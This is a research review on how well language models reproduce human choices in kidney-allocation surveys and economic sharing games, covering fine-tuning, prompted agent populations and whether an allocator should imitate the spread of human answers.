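People in the small survey chose to flip a coin in 275 of the 930 answers where they had that option, or 30%. The models rarely did, and even Claude, which flipped most often among them, did so much less than people. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin with other ways of declining to choose, such as "Neither patient deserves the kidney" or "I need more information". The wording affected Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but no version led the models to decline often.

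The conversation history may explain a little of this, because a model may continue the pattern of its earlier firm choices when they are in the same conversation. When each pair came in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose to flip a coin for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama did so for one.

Newer models gave almost the opposite result in a related task. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In each story, two patients need a kidney, and one of them has a history of drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. On a five-point scale, models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people at 4.42. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models overwhelmingly chose to decide at random.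 Extended reasoning, if anything, made them more likely to do so.

The two studies differ in their prompts as well as in the age of their models. In the later stories, one patient got the kidney because of the other's behaviour, and the questions were about responsibility and whether such a decision was fair. This wording presents the choice as one about blame, and the models may have learned to avoid penalizing patients for their conduct. In the earlier prompts, "2 drinks per day" was one more number to compare. Giving the original 14 pairs to the newer models would separate the effect of the wording from that of the models.

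### Training on people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning, or further training on examples, would make models' choices more like people's. They used the larger survey by McElfresh and colleagues, training on 30 choices from each of 132 people (3,960 in all) and testing on each person's other 10 choices. Their method, low-rank adaptation, adds a small set of trainable numbers to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows the percentage of test choices that each model predicted correctly before and after training, along with the results for two simple programs that learned only from the survey.

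| | Must choose a patient | May flip a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 → 69 | 41 → 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 → 74 | 46 → 59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58 → 77 | 45 → 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 → 72 | 41 → 56 |
| Decision tree | 78 | 64 |
| Small neural network | 77 | 67 |

Every model improved considerably, partly by learning to favour lighter drinkers more often. The best model only matched the simple programs, so the models' existing knowledge of kidneys and ethics gave them no visible advantage.

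Better training might not raise these scores much, because the input described the patients but not the person choosing, and information about that person does help. When Dickerson and colleagues trained a separate small neural network on 20 choices from each person, it predicted 82% of that person's other choices in the version without a coin. Language models that saw the same 20 choices in the prompt made little use of them. They predicted at most 64% correctly, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57%.

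Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, which none of them had done before, but it taught them very little about when people are undecided. Fewer than 40% of their flips were for pairs where the person had also flipped, and they missed more than 75% of the flips that people made. Even random flips would match a person's flip 30% of the time if people flipped in 30% of cases, as in the small survey.

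### Is indecision a judgement or noise?

A coin flip might mean that someone has no preference, in which case replacing it with a random choice loses nothing. McElfresh and colleagues tested this by comparing their two small groups. The group with a coin chose the less popular patient in 8% of answers and flipped in 30%. If those who flipped had no preference, half of them should choose the less popular patient when they have to decide, raising the figure to 23%. The group without a coin chose that patient in only 17% of answers, which is consistent with about seven in ten of the people who would have flipped leaning towards the more popular patient.

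Many people therefore seem to have a preference that they would rather not act on. For one pair, 54 of 60 people chose the same patient when they had to choose, but 35 of 62 flipped a coin when that was also an option. A model trained only on forced choices would learn a strong preference from that pair but not people's reluctance to act on it.

People's reasons for flipping a coin vary. McElfresh and colleagues calculated a utility u for each patient from age, drinking and dependants, then tested several rules for when people flip. The rule that people flip when the patients are too similar (|u(i) − u(j)| is below a threshold λ) fit best for 29 of the 106 people who flipped at least once. For another 22, the best fit was flipping when both patients had a high utility. For 11, it was flipping when the patients were very different, which is hard to explain as indifference.

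Noise is easier to see when the same person answers the same question twice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between the same pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. For pairs that divided the respondents, 10 to 18% of answers on average differed from the person's usual choice. For pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, at most 1% did in the larger of the paper's two studies. Respondents in that study had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time, so few of the changes were slips. People changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult.

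Some of the changes may also reflect people changing their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) found that simple AI models predicted kidney choices less accurately over time and for people whose answers were unstable.

A model that is supposed to represent people should be able to answer with a coin flip, since respondents chose to give that answer. There is much less reason for it to copy people's changes of answer by picking the other patient in 14% of runs, since a real patient would then lose a kidney because the model was imitating inconsistency. The right response to a coin flip depends on why the respondent chose it. Two equally strong claims could justify a lottery, missing information is a reason to get more of it, and someone who doesn't want the responsibility should pass the case to a person who has it.

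### Surveys as a standard for organ allocation

Surveys can reasonably be used to test whether models choose as people do, but they are a poor basis for deciding who should get a kidney. Fetzer notes that the respondents had no specified medical training. They might not know, for example, how much skin cancer in remission shortens a life. Forcing people to choose can also make trivial differences decisive. McElfresh and colleagues repeatedly found that people who had to choose gave the kidney to whichever patient drank one drink fewer, although most would rather have flipped a coin. They warn that data collected this way may be biased against people who drink more than average.

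Leaving the public out is still hard to justify, because medical training doesn't settle how much a patient's children should count. Freedman and colleagues suggest involving patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, and they advise against using their own survey's weights in practice. They also point out that when one patient's score is more than four times another's, it means only that people choose the first patient very reliably, not that saving that patient is four times as important.

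The researchers tested the weights in a simulated kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. The algorithm first arranged as many transplants as possible and used the weights only to break ties. Even so, patients with the most popular profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the least popular one, whereas the standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients whatever their profile. Using nearly equal weights in the same order made very little difference. A ranking that 60% of respondents support can therefore affect patients' chances as much as one that nearly everyone supports.

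## Making models reproduce the spread of human answers

Fine-tuning on kidney choices made models agree with people more often, but the models learned little about when people are undecided. Han and colleagues had a similar problem when they fine-tuned two models on the pirate questions. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) instead left the model unchanged and had it play several characters whose combined answers should resemble a population's.

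### Fine-tuning on 1,190 answers

Han and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, as in the kidney study. For each large table W of the model's numbers that they chose to adjust, the trained model calculates with

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Training changes only B and A. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million numbers, but with the width of 32 that Han and colleagues chose, B and A hold only 320,000 between them.

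Each model made one training pass through 1,190 human answers to 298 questions. The test used 310 answers to the remaining 74 questions. Unlike in the main experiment, the models saw each question without the earlier ones from the same conversation. The table shows the percentage of test answers that each model matched before and after training, and the percentage matched by always giving the most common human answer to each question.

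| Question | Information shown | Phi-4-14B | Gemma-3-27B | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable? | Own bundle only | 55.7 → 78.7 | 32.8 → 70.5 | 88.5 |
| Acceptable? | All bundles | 27.4 → 79.5 | 79.5 → 79.5 | 84.9 |
| Acceptable? | All bundles, others' values | 5.7 → 64.2 | 37.7 → 64.2 | 79.2 |
| Swap? | All bundles | 80.6 → 88.1 | 70.1 → 16.4 | 88.1 |
| Swap? | All bundles, others' values | 60.7 → 53.6 | 58.2 → 17.9 | 66.1 |
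| Average | | 46.0 → 72.8 | 55.7 → 49.7 | 81.4 |

Phi-4's average rose by 27 points after training, but much of the gain came from accepting every share when it could see all the bundles and had to judge whether its own share was acceptable. Gemma's scores on the same two versions are identical to Phi-4's, so it had apparently begun to accept every share too.

Phi-4's starting score of 5.7% is oddly low. Han and colleagues describe the untrained model as mostly refusing, but refusing every share would have matched 35.8% of the answers in that version. Many of its replies may not have counted as either yes or no. If so, part of the improvement came from learning to answer in the expected form.

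On the swap questions, Gemma lost 54 points in one version and 40 in the other. It probably did worse than a program that always kept its share, since people kept 31% of theirs. Han and colleagues call this confusion. Phi-4's score didn't collapse, and it matched 88.1% of people's answers when it saw only its own values. A program that always gave the same answer could not have matched that many, because people kept nearly all the envy-free shares and swapped most of the others.

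These results come from a single random seed and about 60 test answers per version. Training also updated Gemma's weights after every four answers and Phi-4's after every eight, so Gemma received twice as many updates, each based on half as many answers. Han and colleagues conclude that there is too little human data available for this kind of training, but they don't extend this conclusion to fine-tuning in general.

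### Accuracy and the loss of the minority

Scoring models by pointwise accuracy adds to the problem, because it favours a model that always gives the majority's answer over one that reproduces the split. Training on individual answers doesn't have to produce such a model, though. Suppose a share p of people accept and the model gives acceptance a probability of q. The usual training method tries to reduce the average loss

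−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = p. If three in four people accept a share, a model with enough data should therefore learn to give acceptance a probability of 75%. The minority disappears when the model has to answer at temperature 0, the setting Han and colleagues used for Phi-4. Phi-4 might have learned something close to people's rate of acceptance and still have said yes to every question. Its probabilities would show whether it had, but the study reports only its answers.

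Learning which shares people refuse also could not have helped Phi-4 much. When all the bundles were visible, giving the most common human answer to each question matched only four more of the 73 test answers than accepting everything.

Replacing individual answers with the majority's answer makes the collapse much more likely, because p is then 1 for every question that most people would answer yes. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes a method that trains on the disagreement and gives more weight to the items that divide people most. The method matched the spread of human answers better than training on majority labels did, but the tasks were recognizing emotions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

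A much larger experiment supports the point about individual answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. After training on individual answers, two models came 26% and 30% closer to the human distributions in studies they hadn't seen. Preference optimization, which trains a model to rate the respondent's actual answer above a different person's, predicted individuals best.

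In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later tested these models on economic games. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' choices and people's, which is how far answers would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. A Llama model trained on individual answers had a distance of 16.3, the smallest of the 20 models tested, while the version trained by preference optimization had a distance of 26.4. But the preference-optimized version was better at predicting one player's next move, with an average error of 27.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 39.5 for the other. Both versions started from the same model and the same survey data, so the training method probably explains the difference.

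Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 649,394 records, including choices in economic games. The models' match to the distribution of human answers improved by 46 to 63%, while their predictions about individuals improved by only 4 to 12%. This suggests Han and colleagues were right to want more data. But these figures are averages that also cover personality questionnaires, so they don't show how much the models improved at sharing money. The games also didn't involve dividing goods.

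### Matching the spread without human training data

Some models come closer to the human spread without training on human choices. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In five economic games, including the dictator and ultimatum games, the four leading decision models were significantly closer to the human distribution than language models in 79 of 80 comparisons.

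The language models did better on another measure, which compares one answer from a model with one from a person and counts a win for the answer that is more common among people. Suppose again that 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A program that always answers A wins 40% of the comparisons, while a randomly chosen person wins only 24%. Several language models beat people on this measure, which shows that it is a poor way to judge whether a model reproduces the whole range of human answers.

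Saxena and colleagues also compared the models with random guessing, which spreads answers evenly over all the options. Random guessing did well on the distance measure because people's choices were widely spread in some games. Only decision models among the leading four clearly beat it. Any claim that a model reproduces the variety of human answers therefore needs a comparison with random guessing.

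### A population of three agents

Manning and Horton took their human data from experiments that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002. In six of the games, person B chose between two divisions of money. In one game, the options were 400 for person A and 600 for person B, or 700 for A and 300 for B. People were fairly evenly divided in every game except one, in which everyone rejected an option that was worse for both players.

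Unmodified GPT-4o didn't divide in this way. Manning and Horton asked it for 1,000 answers per game, and it strongly favoured the option on the right in nearly every game. The percentage of its answers choosing the left option differed from the human percentage by an average of 42 points. Newer models haven't solved the problem. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that no unmodified model matched the amount human dictators give, and only one of twelve matched the average human offer in the ultimatum game.

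To build a more varied population, Manning and Horton wrote a prompt with three scales from 1 to 10. They measure how much an agent cares about the total payoff (efficiency), its own payoff and fairness between the players. A candidate population has three agents, each with its own three numbers. GPT-4o answers 30 times as each agent, and the pooled answers give the share of the population that chooses the left option. The error is the average distance from the human share:

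error = (1/6) Σ |human share − simulated share|

where the sum runs over the six games. The search began with five random populations. A method called Bayesian optimization then used the errors found so far to choose 15 more populations to try, one after another. The best of the 20 had these settings:

| Agent | Efficiency | Self-interest | Inequality aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
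| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

This population cut the error from 42 points to 20. The agents' scores are settings that work with GPT-4o, not measurements of three types of people. The first agent, for example, has the highest possible score for both self-interest and fairness, and the prompt doesn't explain what to do when they conflict. Three agents are also too few to reproduce every split. If each always gives the same answer to a given game, the population can only divide in thirds, and it will miss an even split by at least 17 points.

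### New games and irrelevant traits

Manning and Horton then tested the same three agents on 20 two-stage games from Charness and Rabin. In these games, person A either takes a fixed division or lets person B choose between two others. In one game, A could take 800 and leave B with nothing, or let B choose between keeping all 800 and giving each of them 400. Among human players, 68% of those in A's position took the 800, while 45% of those in B's position chose to keep everything and 55% chose to share equally.

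In another pair of games, the spread of answers depended heavily on A's earlier decision. In both, B chose between (400, 400) and (750, 400), so B got 400 either way. Only 6% chose the equal division when A would have had to give up (750, 0) to let B choose, but 33% did when A would have had to give up (550, 550). Letting B choose raised B's payoff by 400 in the first game and lowered it by 150 in the second. Some people apparently withheld money from an A who had made them worse off. The agents' prompt has no scale for rewarding help or punishing harm.

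As a check, Manning and Horton repeated the search with traits that should have nothing to do with sharing money: fondness for the sitcom *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim. The table shows the average errors in percentage points.

| Games | Unmodified GPT-4o | Fitted agents | Irrelevant traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six games used for fitting | 42 | 20 | no better than unmodified |
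| 20 two-stage games, person A | 52 | 17 | about the same as unmodified |
| 20 two-stage games, person B | 29 | 15 | slightly better than unmodified |
| Eight new three-player games | 25.9 | 20.6 | 26.4 |

The irrelevant traits never improved the fit to the original six games, so adding variety to the prompts wasn't enough. The fitted agents were closer to people than unmodified GPT-4o in 31 of the 40 decisions in the two-stage games.

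The last row is the hardest test, because GPT-4o can't have been trained on the results. Manning and Horton registered their plan in advance and recruited 494 people. In a typical choice, the chooser could get $1.00 while two others got $0.75 each, or get $0.50 while the others got $1.00 each. The fitted agents reduced the error by about a fifth, much less than in the older games.

Predicting an even split in every game might have done as well. People were fairly evenly split in seven of the new games and unanimous in the eighth. If the seven splits were on average within 15 points of half, this method would have given an error of 19 points or less. Manning and Horton don't report this comparison for the allocation games, but they do report a comparison with random guessing for a larger test of 1,490 strategy games. Agents fitted to an earlier strategy game gave people's actual choices 1.54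 times the probability that unmodified GPT-4o did, but only 1.22 times the probability that an even spread did.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. Prompts that described how much people care about others' payoffs brought models closer to human play in a sequential game. In one version of the game, though, random choices were still closer to human play than all but two of the models were.

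### An adviser and a simulated population

The prompted population needed far less human data than fine-tuning did. Manning and Horton fitted it to the percentages from six games, whereas Han and colleagues used 1,190 answers and made one of their two models worse. But this comparison favours prompting, because each of the six games offered only two options and stated the payoffs. When the task is to divide goods, an agent that cares about equality still has to find an equal division, and the persona prompts that Hosseini and Khanna tried seldom produced one.

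Han and colleagues also tested their approach on new questions of the same kind, while Manning and Horton tested theirs on games with different rules and numbers of players. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined such changes more systematically in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, using three families of games, including bargaining and contributions to a shared fund. Profiles based on earlier players improved predictions for new designs within a family. Predictions for a different family improved unevenly, and some profiles made them worse than using no profile. A profile with one well-chosen trait did about as well as one with many, so adding more scales to Manning and Horton's prompt might not help.

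Fine-tuning produces a single model that a mediator can ask whether a $58 share is acceptable, whereas the three agents together produce a forecast, for example that two-thirds of people would accept it. None of the agents is suitable as an adviser on its own, and the third is almost purely selfish. A mediator who wants a recommendation would still have to work one out from the forecast.

### Should an allocator copy people?

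A model that perfectly reproduced the spread of human answers could still divide goods badly. In instance 6, about a third of the Bonn students gave everyone 45 when everyone could have had more. A model that reproduced their answers would do the same to about one family in three, chosen at random. Two families with identical goods and wishes could receive different divisions, and the model could not give either family a reason for the difference.

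Carelessness also adds to the spread of human answers. Saxena and colleagues used data from a field experiment in which job applicants chose between two positions. The original researchers estimated that 25 to 30% of the applicants weren't paying attention and chose at random. Someone simulating a labour market might want to include those applicants, but there is no reason for an allocator to imitate their random choices.

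A model that gives the same answers as people may rely on different principles. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people and models on 500 moral questions. The models often agreed with the majority but put different weight on considerations such as harm, desert and keeping promises. Training on answers alone may leave this difference in place, and it could matter in new cases where those considerations conflict.

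Han and colleagues accept part of the objection. They note that societies define fairness differently and don't claim that any one criterion is correct, so they offer their results as a diagnosis, not a prescription. But they argue that a model with one fixed rule can't represent people who disagree, and they want researchers to collect data that preserve the disagreement.

These positions are compatible if the allocator treats people's likely answers as information and makes its recommendation separately. Suppose 60% of heirs would call division A the fairest and 40% would choose B, but a third of all the heirs would refuse A and almost none would refuse B. A mediator who knew only the most common answer would propose A, but knowing the whole spread would give them a good reason to propose B. Likewise, a negotiator who knows that most people accept a share just under a quarter can take such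 an offer to its client instead of rejecting it, even if its own standard is stricter.

This reply seems right to me only about prediction, since a forecast of what people will accept is just as useful to someone who wants to exploit them. A selfish proposer in the ultimatum game could use it to find the lowest offer most people would take. Whether the forecast leads to fairer divisions depends on the aim someone gives the allocator.
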